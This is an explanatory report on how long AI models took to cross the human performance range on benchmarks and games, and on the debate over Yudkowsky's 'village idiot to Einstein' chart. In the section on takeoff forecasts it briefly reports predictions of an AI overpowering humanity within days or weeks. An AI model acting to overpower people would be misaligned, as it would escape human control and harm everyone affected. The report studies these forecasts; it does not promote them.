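# Benchmarks where frontier AI models stayed below or within the human range

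## What it means to stay below or within the human range

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems with each other or with people. Since 2023, frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date) have overtaken human experts on many benchmarks. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) lists graduate-level science questions, competition mathematics, software engineering and structured diagnostic reasoning among the tasks where models have done so. According to Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026*, tests that their makers expected to stay hard for years now challenge models for only months.

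On other tests, models stayed below or within the human range for much longer. Most adults can solve the visual puzzles in ARC-AGI, yet language models failed at them for years. On research-engineering work, AI agents beat human experts over a couple of hours but lost to them over longer periods. These slow cases may count against the narrow-range claim, a common view that AI passes quickly from the level of a weak human to that of the best human because the two are close together. Whether they do depends on what "below" and "within" the human range mean, which in turn depends on the scores of actual people.

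### Human baselines and the human range

A human baseline is the measured score of a stated group of people on a benchmark under stated conditions. Changing the group or the conditions changes the score, often by a lot. In an informal test reported in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) gave six university students 20 problems drawn at random from their set of 12,500 high-school competition problems. The students had one hour and did all calculations by hand. The one who disliked mathematics solved 8, one who felt ambivalent about it solved 13, and two who liked it solved 14 and 15. Two competition veterans, one of them a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, solved 18 each.

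The human range on a benchmark runs from the score of a weak or untrained person to that of the best person. On MATH it ran from about 40%, scored by a university student who dislikes mathematics, to 90%, scored by a medallist. Both ends are uncertain, partly because the sample had only 20 problems, so each was worth five points. The true bottom is probably lower, since the student had still studied more mathematics than most adults. The medallist missed two problems through arithmetic slips, and Hendrycks and colleagues put expert performance at 100% given enough time. The models of 2021 scored between 3.0% and 6.9%, which is below the range even allowing for this uncertainty.

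A human baseline depends on who is sampled as well as how many. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recommend testing a demographically representative group of adults with at least an upper secondary education on the same tasks as the model, with the same instructions and tools. The model's result is the percentage of that group it outperforms. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) points out that a sample of the whole world population would include babies and people with age-related cognitive decline, and that AI might meet that baseline more easily than one from healthy, educated adults.

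The word "expert" is also imprecise. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in experimental research, gave each task to at least two specialists and took the best attempt as its expert baseline, so a model that only matches the typical specialist falls below that baseline. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemistry and biology evaluations, developers should state how many people took part, their qualifications and how they were recruited. Developers should also give a reason if the summary figure for people is neither an average nor the same measure as the model's. Credentials do not reliably predict who scores higher. On 79 problems from *Soohak* (2026), a benchmark of research-level mathematics, the best of five human teams consisted of mathematics majors with olympiad experience, who outscored a team of researchers with doctorates. The teams had a time limit, while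 the models had a limit on how much text they could generate, and there is no agreed way to convert one limit into the other.

Good human baselines are also scarce. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise* sorted published human scores into tiers, from average human to top performer, and most tiers had only two to four scores. For MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects, the lab found scores of 34.5% for online crowd workers and 89.8% for experts, but the expert figure is an estimate by the exam's creators. A follow-up from the same lab, *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), explains that people and models cannot be placed on one scale because most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles and close to chance on graduate science questions, while many models do the reverse. This report therefore defines the human range separately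 for each benchmark, and a model within the range on one benchmark may be outside it on another.

### Three durations

Once a benchmark has a human range, the best AI system's progress can be divided into three periods: below the weakest person's score, inside the range, and between the best person's score and the maximum the test allows. The length of the second period is the crossing time, which is how long the best AI system takes to go from the bottom of the human range to the top. Any of the three periods can last for years, and a long period means something quite different in each case.

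The narrow-range claim concerns how long AI takes to cross the human range. Suppose models score near zero on a test for ten years and then go from the level of a weak amateur to that of a champion in one. The ten years near zero are roughly what one would expect if the human range were a small part of the full range of ability. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* estimates that chess programs took about forty years to climb from a rating of 1300 to 2800, on a scale where a beginner has around 800 and the world champion around 2800. Go programs needed about 25 years to cover most of the distance between beginner and top professional. A defender of the narrow-range claim has to explain why progress within the human range was so slow in these games.

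How long AI models score above the best person on a benchmark depends on how many of its questions nobody can answer and how many have a wrong answer in the key, so we can learn little about people from it. Chess ratings, by contrast, have no maximum.

An advantage of measuring the range in time rather than points is that the dates on which a model overtook the weakest student and the medallist don't depend on the test's scale. Whether 40% to 90% on MATH is "wide" does depend on it, since a point near the top of a test may be much harder to gain than one in the middle. But calendar time only loosely tracks effort. AI Impacts is mainly interested in how hard it is to build a machine of a given level, and a year of AI development used far more money and computing in 2024 than in 1984. A benchmark also can't show how long models stayed below the human range unless someone wrote it while they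 were still below it.

In 2021, AI models scored below the human range on MATH and looked likely to stay there indefinitely. Hendrycks and colleagues extrapolated from the models they had and calculated that reaching 40% would take a model with about 10<sup>35</sup> parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), which they called impractical. They added that large gains would need new algorithms. Three years later, Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024) reported about 60% for Claude 3 Opus, slightly below the student who felt ambivalent about mathematics. That September, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported 94.8% for o1, a reasoning model, meaning a language model trained to write a long chain of working before it answers. This was above the medallist's score, so models went from below the human range to above it in three and a half years. The comparison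 is a little unfair to the medallist, who worked with a pencil and had only an hour.

### GPQA Diamond, a fast case

GPQA is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, published in November 2023. Its hardest part, GPQA Diamond, has 198 questions with four options each, so random guessing earns 25%. Anthropic describes these as questions whose answers specialists in the field agreed on, but which experts from other fields got wrong despite spending more than 30 minutes on each with full internet access.

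That selection shapes the human baselines. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab lists 81.2% for specialists answering in their own field and 21.9% for people with or working towards a doctorate in another field. The second figure is worse than guessing, as expected for a set of questions that such people got wrong. The first is probably too high, because the questions were also chosen as ones that specialists got right. OpenAI later recruited its own experts with doctorates, who had no part in choosing the questions, and they scored 69.7%. That is likely the fairer number, and evidently the source of the "expert baseline of 70%" in OpenAI's *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025). Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* quotes 65% for experts and 34% for skilled non-experts, but those figures are for the larger GPQA set.

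Model scores rose as follows. The figures come from different testers, whose methods differed somewhat. Anthropic, for instance, averaged ten runs because single runs varied so much. The figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet comes from Anthropic's June 2024 addendum.

| Date of result | Model | GPQA Diamond | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 28.1% | Anthropic |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 | 35.7% | Anthropic |
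| March 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 50.4% | Anthropic |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.4% | Anthropic |
| September 2024 | o1 | 77.3% | OpenAI |
| December 2024 | o3 | 87.7% | Stanford HAI |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 92% | OpenAI |
| October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 96.3% | Artificial Analysis |

Which model first beat human experts depends on which experts it is compared with. OpenAI names o1, based on a comparison with experts it recruited, while Stanford HAI names o3, based on an expert score of 81.2%.

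The start of the crossing is just as debatable, because GPT-3.5 already scored slightly above guessing when the benchmark appeared. GPT-4, released in March 2023, is the first model in the table clearly inside the range. o1 followed 18 months later, and o3 21 months later. Counting from GPT-3.5's public debut in ChatGPT in November 2022 gives about two years. Counting from the benchmark's publication gives only ten months to o1, and much of the talk of tests falling "in months" is based on figures like this. Some of that speed is an artefact of GPQA appearing after models had already begun to climb. Even so, two years is much shorter than the forty years the crossing took in chess.

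This may not count as a full crossing of the human range. Both expert baselines are averages, and the best chemist would presumably have scored higher than 69.7% or 81.2% on the chemistry questions. No one person earned either score, because each expert answered questions in a single field. The models' scores are averages too, and o1 scored 92.8% on the physics questions but 64.7% on the chemistry ones. OpenAI cautioned that beating the experts it recruited did not make o1 more capable than someone with a doctorate in all respects.

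Progress on GPQA slowed sharply after models passed the expert baselines. Scores rose by 52 points in the 21 months between GPT-4's release and o3, and by less than 9 in nearly two years after that. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks* (2026) credited GPQA with "remarkable staying power" but called it saturated, meaning that top scores had become too high to tell models apart. The testing company Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models, and the top score in its *GPQA Diamond* (2026) is 95.45%. Much of GPQA's long life therefore came after models had passed the expert baselines, and that period is not evidence of how much people differ on the test.

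### The slow cases

ARC-AGI-1, released in 2019, is a set of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new grid. AI models scored below the human range for about five years, until the scores jumped with OpenAI's o3 in December 2024.

RE-Bench, from the evaluation organisation METR, gives AI agents and human experts the same research-engineering problems and the same total working time. When METR published the test in late 2024, agents were already ahead of experts when that time was short but still behind them when it was long, so only the results for long working times were within the human range.

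Humanity's Last Exam consists of 2,500 expert-vetted questions across mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. People disagree about where its human range lies, and therefore about how long models stayed below or within it. Anyone with near-perfect marks would be what Asianet Newsable's *AI Could Beat All Human Experts Within a Year* calls a "universal expert", and no such person exists. If the top of the range is the best score one individual could get, models may have passed it early and been approaching the test's ceiling since then. If it is the combined score of specialists who each answer in their own field, as with the baselines on GPQA Diamond, models stayed below the top of the range for much longer.

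## The view that the human range is narrow

The best-known argument that the human range is narrow comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He illustrated it in his lectures with a chart, which he explained in the essay *My Childhood Role Model* (2008). The chart places a mouse, a chimpanzee, the "village idiot" and Einstein near the left end of a line of intelligence that continues a long way to the right. In everyday life, he argues, people instead picture a line with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other.

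Yudkowsky argues that the human range is narrow because human brains share the same basic anatomy. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, though Einstein may have had some minor genetic "engine tweaks". A chimpanzee's brain design differs far more from either of theirs, and a chimpanzee could not tell the two apart. In a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) complained that the word "intelligence" makes people think of Einstein instead of humans in general. He wrote that the differences intelligence tests pick up are like "millimeter height differences among a species of giants".

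When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the chart at a conference in 2006, he objected that Einstein should be far to the right. Yudkowsky was speechless, because he had reserved that side for something like a "Jupiter Brain", a computer the size of a planet. He admits that such examples come from fiction and prove nothing, but they suggest that he drew the chart mainly to show how far intelligence could exceed Einstein's.

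The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the chart to describe how AI would progress over time. In a TED talk excerpted by CSER, a research centre on existential risk, he describes AI needing many years of hard work to reach the level of a mouse, many more to reach a chimpanzee, and more still to reach the village idiot. Then, "a few moments later, we are beyond Ed Witten", one of the leading physicists alive. Bostrom is more cautious in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), where he uses Yudkowsky's comparison partly to argue that people may overlook an AI's progress while it still seems stupid, and then be startled when it overtakes them.

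### From similar brains to fast progress

AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* sets out the argument that the human range is narrow before rejecting it. According to the argument, all human brains have nearly the same design, so tiny changes are enough to get from the least intelligent person to the most intelligent. An engineer who has built a machine as intelligent as the least intelligent person would therefore have done almost all the work needed to build a genius. AI should then cross the human range "in a blink", without spending years at the level of a mediocre employee.

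Supporters also cite other measures of distance. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) argues that the gap between mouse and chimpanzee is immense and the gap between an average person and Einstein trivial, whether measured by evolutionary work, number of neurons, brain structure or performance on various tasks. But performance is the measure in dispute, since the question is how far apart people are in performance.

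Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* is sceptical of a hard takeoff, a very rapid rise from human-level to vastly superhuman AI, but calls the village-idiot comparison one of the strongest arguments for it. The essay quotes an evolutionary version of the argument from the blogger Scott Alexander: evolution took twenty million years to get from cows with sharp horns to hominids with sharp spears, while getting from spears to nuclear weapons took only tens of thousands. But it warns against reading these timelines as measures of difficulty, because for most of those twenty million years natural selection was mainly improving traits other than intelligence, whereas human culture rewards intelligence heavily.

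The weakest step in the argument is the inference that if two brains differ little in design, it takes little engineering to get from one level of ability to the other. AI Impacts points out that you can often make a machine worse by breaking a random part, but this doesn't mean the machine was easy to design or that adding a random part would improve it. Harmful mutations enter the human genome in every generation, so people would differ in ability even if the best brains were very hard to improve on. A brain-dead person's brain also has much the same architecture as a healthy one, but nobody concludes that an AI with the abilities of a brain-dead person is close to having those of a healthy one.

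The similarity of human brains does support a more modest claim. If a village idiot's brain and Einstein's are about the same size and use about the same energy, a computer powerful enough to match one could presumably match the other, given the right program. The similarity doesn't show how long it would take to find that program.

Another argument for a narrow range relies on measurements of people's abilities rather than on brain anatomy. In 1935 the psychologist David Wechsler compared the best and worst of every thousand people on abilities that have a true zero, including physical ones such as running. The best were often only two or three times as good as the worst. Those who cite Wechsler today see no obvious reason why the ratio couldn't have been ten or a hundred, and they take its small size as a sign that all people share the same basic design.

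This regularity is real, but it's hard to apply to benchmarks. Few benchmarks have a true zero, since scoring 0% on hard competition problems doesn't mean having no mathematical ability. A small ratio between the best and worst human scores also doesn't mean that AI models will cross the range quickly. On MATH, the best of the six students scored only 2.25 times as high as the weakest, but AI models took up to three and a half years to get from the weakest student's score to the best student's.

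Whether the human range looks narrow can depend on whether one subtracts scores or divides them. In a 1960s experiment, animals and people learned to pick the odd one out of a group of objects. Monkeys needed 1,470 trials, chimpanzees 1,310, children aged four to six 760, and the best group of people 138. The best group needed 622 fewer trials than the children, who needed 710 fewer than the monkeys, so the gap between the two human groups is slightly smaller by subtraction. It is much larger by division, because the best group learned 5.5 times as fast as the children, who learned only 1.9 times as fast as the monkeys. The human range isn't tiny on either calculation, although young children are an odd choice for its lower end.

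### Room above people and time to cross

The village-idiot chart has no units, so "tiny" could mean several things. Einstein might have been vastly more intelligent than the village idiot, with scientific output rising in proportion to intelligence, or only slightly more intelligent, with output rising very steeply. No observation could distinguish these two descriptions, because they express the same facts on different scales. Testing the chart's claim requires restating it in terms of something measurable, such as years of development.

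People have read two different claims into it. One is that intelligence can go far above the human level. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of Bostrom's book, Brundage (2015) takes the book's comparison to mean that the village idiot is probably closer to Einstein than Einstein is to a superintelligence. Bostrom argues this because software can be copied and edited, and its memory and processing power are easy to expand. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio doubts this. Brundage reports that Bengio thinks AI may one day reach a limit because the complexity of problems grows exponentially, and that people may face the same limit.

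The other claim, that the human range is narrow, is about speed. Neither claim implies the other. If Bengio is right, AI could advance quickly from village idiot to Einstein and then stop improving just above Einstein's level. AI could also take fifty years to reach Einstein's level even if it could eventually go far beyond it.

Only the narrow-range claim predicts anything about benchmarks. A test with a maximum score can't measure how much room there is above the best person, but it can measure how long models take to cross the human range. If the claim is right, that time should be short, and on any given date the best models should score either worse than almost everyone or better than everyone on most benchmarks.

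Bostrom presumably did not mean his "few moments" literally. In his book, a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. He thought the fast and moderate versions deserved serious attention, but he did not exclude the slow one. Yudkowsky made a bolder prediction in his debate with the economist Robin Hanson, which was later published as a book. He expected a local jump in AI capability on "a timescale of weeks or hours rather than years or decades". Alexander once illustrated the idea with an AI that is as smart as a cow on 1 January and has started building a ring around the sun by 1 February. A former MIRI employee recalls understanding Yudkowsky to mean that AI would go from almost no capacity for intellectual work to overpowering humanity within days, weeks or months.

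Most of these forecasts cover more than the human range. Bostrom's categories begin at human level and end at superintelligence, while Alexander's example begins with a cow. Most also depend on a second reason for speed, that an AI able to do AI research could improve itself. The *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) explains fast takeoff with an imaginary scale on which a chimpanzee scores 30, the village idiot 60 and Einstein 200. The human range spans 140 points on this scale, compared with 30 between the chimpanzee and the village idiot. Takeoff is still fast in this example because progress reaches a critical mass around human level and then accelerates.

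Human researchers did most of the work behind the models of 2023 to 2025, so a slow crossing in those years is evidence against a narrow range but provides little evidence about how fast a self-improving AI would cross it. Even the quick crossings, such as the 18 to 21 months on GPQA Diamond, took far longer than days or weeks. The forty years in chess don't fit any version of the claim.

### Yudkowsky's 2025 concession

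In 2025 a user of the social network X wrote that the chart had proved "completely wrong". Yudkowsky replied that he had indeed underestimated the distance, "at least partially out of youthful idealism". In his defence, he said that crossing it had taken less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, and that models had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, both released in 2024. He added that he had won when his peers made a clear bet against him on the matter.

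Seven per cent of 75 years is five and a quarter years, which puts the start of the crossing in about 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3. Starting from GPT-4o or o1 instead gives roughly one year. The figure depends heavily on which model counts as the village idiot, and there is no agreed way to choose one. The crossing was also unfinished, since Yudkowsky was not saying that the models of 2025 matched Einstein, so the percentage would keep growing until models did.

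Measuring the crossing as a share of AI's history is a lenient test, because even a seven-year crossing would be less than a tenth of the total. Chess still fails it, because the crossing took up most of the field's history to that point. A stricter test would count effort instead of years. Spending has grown so much that the share of all AI effort that went into crossing the human range must be much higher than 7%.

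Yudkowsky didn't name the bet, but it was probably the one he made with Paul Christiano over whether AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expected more gradual progress. Two systems based on language models reached gold-medal standard in 2025. This is good evidence that Yudkowsky predicted the pace of progress in mathematics better than Christiano, but weaker evidence for the chart, which was supposed to apply to intelligence in general.

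Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, welcomed the concession but said it was overdue. He had long considered the chart the most obvious example of Yudkowsky and his allies being "super wrong" about AI, and as far as he knew they had never publicly addressed the error. This puzzled another reader, who understood the essay to argue that differences between familiar minds are a poor guide to how much intelligence is possible, and who thought no recent evidence contradicted that. Shlegeris agreed that he had been "sloppy" and said he accepted the essay's point.

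Yudkowsky then told Shlegeris that he had understood him correctly and had nothing to take back. Yudkowsky said he had been wrong about how long AI would take to get from apparent village idiot to apparent Einstein, and had not been talking about the room above Einstein. So Shlegeris's retraction concerns only what the 2008 essay meant. On the narrow-range claim, both agree that Yudkowsky, who made the chart, expected AI to cross the human range faster than it did.

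### Defences of the chart

Others in the same discussion were less ready to give up on the chart. Some thought it was too early to judge, because even the best language models barely reasoned until late 2024, and eight months later two of them had reached gold-medal standard. On this view, the chart would look very good if models surpassed Einstein within a couple of years. This defence is easy to test because it has a rough deadline. But another defender would have counted ten more years, including two major theoretical breakthroughs and a slump in AI research, as close to a vertical line. By that standard, almost none of the times models have taken to cross the human range on recent benchmarks could count against the chart.

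Another defence attributes slow progress within the human range to the way developers build language models. A model first learns to imitate text that people have written. Ordinary writing is easy to collect from the internet, so a model quickly reaches something like ordinary human ability. Collecting enough work by brilliant people is much harder, so progress then slows. On this view, the slowdown comes from a shortage of data and isn't evidence about the distance between ordinary and brilliant minds. Yudkowsky seems to hold roughly this view.

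If the defence is right, scores should rise more slowly once models enter the human range. On GPQA Diamond, they rose faster. The best score in the earlier table rose by about 15 points in the year after GPT-4's release, and by another 27 in the next six months. One critic pointed to a similar pattern in time horizons, which kept growing at least as fast after GPT-4 as before. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long human experts take to do it, that an AI agent is predicted to complete half the time.

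The simple version of the imitation defence therefore fails on GPQA Diamond. A revised version could still hold, because OpenAI trained o1 partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from whether it succeeds. Where a computer can check the answers, a developer needs fewer examples from brilliant people. The revised defence predicts that models will cross the human range quickly on tasks with checkable answers and slowly on other tasks, a prediction that benchmarks could refute. Neither version explains why models stayed below the human range for years on ARC-AGI-1, whose puzzles most adults can solve.

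The view's proponent replied that time horizons were the wrong thing to look at. The proponent argued that a single training run takes a model from random numbers to roughly human level without further help, while each improvement after that needs new research. This may well be true, but benchmark scores from finished models can't test it. That would require testing the same model repeatedly during training to see where its progress slows.

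The knowledge defence divides ability into intelligence and knowledge, where a lot of one can make up for a lack of the other. On this view, today's models reason poorly, but their knowledge hides it because they have read far more than any person, including countless worked solutions. Models move through the human range slowly because adding knowledge raises performance less than adding intelligence would. A small improvement in intelligence might still separate the village idiot from Einstein, as the chart suggests. The person who proposed this defence said they were unsure of it, and suggested measuring intelligence by how much data a learner needs to master something new. People are far ahead by that measure, since a thousand games of chess or Go improve a person's play much more than a program's.

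Critics had a reasonable answer to the example from games. Programs can easily play more games against themselves, so developers have had little reason to make them learn from fewer. The programs are also small, and larger networks generally learn more from the same data. One commenter very roughly estimated that game-playing networks are about a hundred times smaller than language models, which are ten to a hundred times smaller than a human brain. The programs' need for so many games may therefore reflect their size and developers' priorities more than any deep lack of intelligence.

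Benchmarks can test the knowledge defence better than the argument about games can. If the defence is right, models should do well on questions that reward reading and badly on new problems that require little knowledge. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab found a contrast between models' results on graduate science questions and on abstract puzzles that fits this prediction. If models matched the best people on unfamiliar puzzles after seeing only a few examples, that would be strong evidence against the defence. But "knowledge" may come to include knowing how to solve problems. The defence's proponent already counted some of that as knowledge, and wondered whether intelligence might be nothing more. Under such a broad definition, any success by a model could be put down to knowledge, so no result would count against the defence.

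The most sweeping defence is that the chart was never meant to cover language models. If they work in a fundamentally different way from human minds, their slow progress is little evidence of how fast a true general intelligence would get from village idiot to Einstein. A related argument is that models may not have reached the village idiot's level yet, because they still can't replace even the worst professionals in many jobs, despite being better at most of the individual tasks. Employers could test this second argument by finding out whether an AI can do a whole job unaided, but no benchmark score could refute the first, because its defenders can always reply that the model tested was the wrong kind.

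Anyone who dismisses forty years of computer chess because chess programs aren't general minds must also dismiss the fast crossings on MATH and GPQA Diamond, the Olympiad gold medals, and the 7% figure. The chart would then have no support from AI's record, only from the argument from similar brains.

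## The views that the human range is wide, or that there is no single range

The main evidence for a wide human range is that machines have often taken decades to cross it. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI is likely to develop, collected most of this evidence. In *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, its researcher Katja Grace (2015) moved the discussion from brain anatomy to the record of actual programs, which she called "more straightforward evidence". The group later worked out when machines crossed the range on six tasks, and published five of those case studies in 2020 (AI Impacts, 2020).

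### How long machines took to cross

For each task, a researcher chose one level of performance for a beginner and another for the best people, found the first program to reach each level, and counted the years between the two programs.

| Task | From first attempt to beginner level | Beginner level | Top human level | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | about 0 years | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 years |
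| Go | 0 to 19 years | before 1987 | 2017 | over 30 years |
| English draughts | about 4 years | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 years |
| StarCraft | about 0 years | 1998 | 2018 | about 20 years |
| ImageNet (labelling photographs) | over 14 years | 2012 | 2015 | 3 years |
| Diabetic retinopathy (diagnosis from eye images) | no estimate | 1996, already just below expert level | 2016 | 10 to 20 years |

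Chess has the best data, because the Elo system rates players by their results. A player with a 400-point lead has odds of about ten to one. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts the bottom of the human range at 800, a typical beginner's rating. The roboticist Hans Moravec dated a program of that strength to 1957, and Grace preferred this date to an earlier one partly to avoid exaggerating the width of the range. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but winning one match doesn't prove that a program is the better player. Grace therefore ended the crossing in 2006, when the program Rybka was rated 2902 and Kasparov 2851. The crossing took about 49 years by these dates, or 40 if it ended with Deep Blue's win.

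The floor for Go is less certain. Early programs rarely entered human tournaments, so they had no ratings. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, Grace (2020) relied on informed guesses from a Go wiki and from David Fotland, who wrote a successful program. By those guesses, programs were better than human beginners by 1987. For the ceiling, Grace used DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017. In October 2017, a new version won 89 of 100 games against the May version. The October version was stronger than any person, unless Ke would normally have won about nine in ten games against the May version.

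Draughts programs took more than thirty years to get from beginner level to near the best human level. Arthur Samuel of IBM showed his program on television in 1956, and a demonstration to shareholders reportedly raised IBM's stock by fifteen points. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) counts this as weak evidence that the program played at least as well as a beginner. By 1962, the latest plausible date for reaching that level, the program had beaten a man who became Connecticut state champion four years later. In 1994, another program, Chinook, drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew from the match with pancreatic cancer. Chinook never beat Tinsley, so it had probably only come close to the best human level.

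The StarCraft dates are the least satisfactory of the games. Korzekwa's *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) bases the floor on private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs, who thought a program could have beaten a new player without cheating when the game came out in 1998. The ceiling is one strong professional, known as MaNa, who seems to have finished 13th in the 2018 championship standings and lost 5–0 to DeepMind's AlphaStar that December. That match was also played in StarCraft II, while the floor comes from the original game. Fortune's *Artificial intelligence can now beat nearly everyone at video game Starcraft 2* (2019) reports that ten months later DeepMind said its software could beat 99.8% of human players. The twenty years therefore cover the time AI took to reach a high professional level, and passing the very best players took longer.

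AI crossed the human range quickly on ImageNet, where the task is to label photographs with the right category out of a thousand, with five guesses per photograph. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) tested five staff members and friends, who got between 74% and 89% right, with a median of 81%. A neural network called AlexNet passed that median in 2012 with about 85%. The top of the human range is 94.9%, scored by the better of two people who had studied the categories. A Microsoft network beat that score in 2015.

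Three years may be too short, because both ends of this range are close to the middle of human ability. The best program of 2011 got about 74% right, about the same as the weakest of the five people, so starting from that person's score would add a year. The upper end matters more, because hardly anyone practises sorting photographs into a thousand categories and nobody knows what a world-class expert would score. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent follow-up, treats the trained annotator's result as average and puts superhuman performance at half that error rate. By those thresholds, AI took from 2013 to 2017 to cross the human range.

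The comparison for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, doesn't really show AI crossing the whole human range, because no untrained people took part. Johnson, in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, set the benchmark by averaging the results of 14 eye specialists, each marked against the combined judgement of several experts. They caught 82% of cases and correctly cleared 95% of healthy patients. The first program, in 1996, caught 88.4% and cleared 83.5%. In 2016 a Google system matched eight specialists, catching 97.5% and clearing 93.4%, though the second figure is still slightly below the benchmark. Johnson describes this as around ten years of progress, but the dates are twenty years apart.

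Products on the market did worse in later tests, so the best system in a published study may be years ahead of what hospitals can buy. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* describes a comparison of seven algorithms on 311,604 images from US veterans. The algorithms caught between 51% and 86% of cases, and most did no better than human graders.

In poker, the time programs took to cross the human range can depend heavily on where the top of that range is set. The independent follow-up found 18 years between Loki, a 1997 program that played limit Texas hold 'em better than average, and Cepheus, which played it almost perfectly in 2015. But Polaris, developed in 2007, had already beaten a team of six professionals, and counting only to that win gives little more than ten years. Developers tested nearly all poker programs against professionals or other programs, so when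 one first matched an average player is largely guesswork.

Errors of this size hardly affect the results for the three board games. AI took thirty to fifty years to cross the human range in those games, which is still a long time if either date moves by five years. For ImageNet and poker, the choice of people to compare against can double or halve the result, so they are much weaker evidence of how wide the human range is.

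AI Impacts also cites direct evidence of differences among people. William Shockley found in 1957 that the most productive researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. In one year's Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. These gaps are much larger than the factors of two or three that Wechsler found, probably because Wechsler compared basic abilities and Shockley compared output. A scientist who is slightly better at each of several steps may publish far more. AI Impacts acknowledges that learning and non-cognitive skills may explain some of the difference.

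### Good and bad copies of one design

Such large differences look odd if all human brains are so alike. Grace's explanation, published by AI Impacts in 2015, is that the smartest people may have better copies of the same brain design rather than a better design.

She asks the reader to imagine a yard full of nearly identical rocket cars, some of which reach hundreds of miles per hour while others barely move. The slowest has a broken fuel tank, which takes only an afternoon to mend because almost all the design work for a fast car has already been done. Someone building a car from scratch might wrongly conclude that once it is as fast as the slowest car in the yard, it will soon be as fast as the best. Engineers took something like two centuries to get from the first car that could go two miles per hour to a rocket car.

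Harmful mutations, which arise in every generation, could be the equivalent of the broken fuel tank. Natural selection removes them, and it removes the more harmful ones faster. Eventually mutation and selection balance, leaving some harmful mutations in the population, with some people carrying more than others. The resulting spread in ability depends on the mutation rate, the damage an average mutation does and the strength of selection for intelligence, not on how hard it would be to design a better brain. Grace allows that engineers could still learn something from the spread if the harm done by a typical mutation closely tracked the difficulty of designing a slightly better brain.

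Genetic evidence supports part of this. *The differential effects of common and rare genetic variants on cognitive performance*, a study of 6,495 children, found that rare damaging variants lowered cognitive performance. This effect weakened as the children got older, while the effect of common variants grew. *Toward a molecular biology of human intelligence* reports that many genes each have a tiny influence and very few have a large one. So damaging mutations contribute to differences in intelligence, but these studies don't establish that they cause most of those differences. Grace's reply can still hold if they don't, as long as the differences between people are not steps in a designer's progress towards a better brain.

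Her reply removes a reason for thinking the human range is narrow, but it doesn't show that the range is wide. AI Impacts accepts that variation among people is weak evidence about the pace of AI either way.

A reader of Grace's post asked whether computers might also quickly become better copies of one design. Grace answered that it would be strange for a well-funded field to have a good design and only broken copies of it. This seems less strange now. Scores on MATH and GPQA Diamond jumped after OpenAI trained a language model to write out its reasoning before answering. That may have been closer to repairing a broken copy than to inventing a new design. If so, AI covered some of the ground between a mediocre human and an excellent one quickly because it was becoming a better copy of one design, as the reader suggested.

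### Alexander's attempts to reconcile the two views

Scott Alexander, who writes Slate Star Codex, used to find the narrow-range claim convincing, and Go was one of his examples. In September 2015 no program had beaten a professional in a fair game, but by March 2016 AlphaGo had beaten the champion Lee Sedol 4–1, so programs went from professional level to the top in six months. Grace measured from beginner level and found that this took over thirty years. Her evidence persuaded Alexander, but he still found the village-idiot chart compelling, so in 2017 he considered several ways they might both be right.

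He began with Grace's point that mutations account for differences among people, but found that it left too much unexplained. The difference between a mouse and an average person still seems immeasurably greater than the difference between an average person and Einstein.

His next idea was that brains evolved for tasks other than chess. Catching a ball requires the brain to solve hard equations in milliseconds, yet most people can't multiply two two-digit numbers in their heads. Alexander compares this to a child whose parents have locked her powerful gaming computer so that it runs only Minecraft, and who builds a very slow calculator out of Minecraft blocks when she needs one. If people play chess in a similarly roundabout way, weak players may be close to the worst possible, and strong players may be those who can use more of the brain's real power. Alexander gave up on this idea because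 of self-driving cars. Driving relies on vision and movement, which brains evolved for, but in 2017 he thought the cars had been stuck for some time between the worst and best human drivers.

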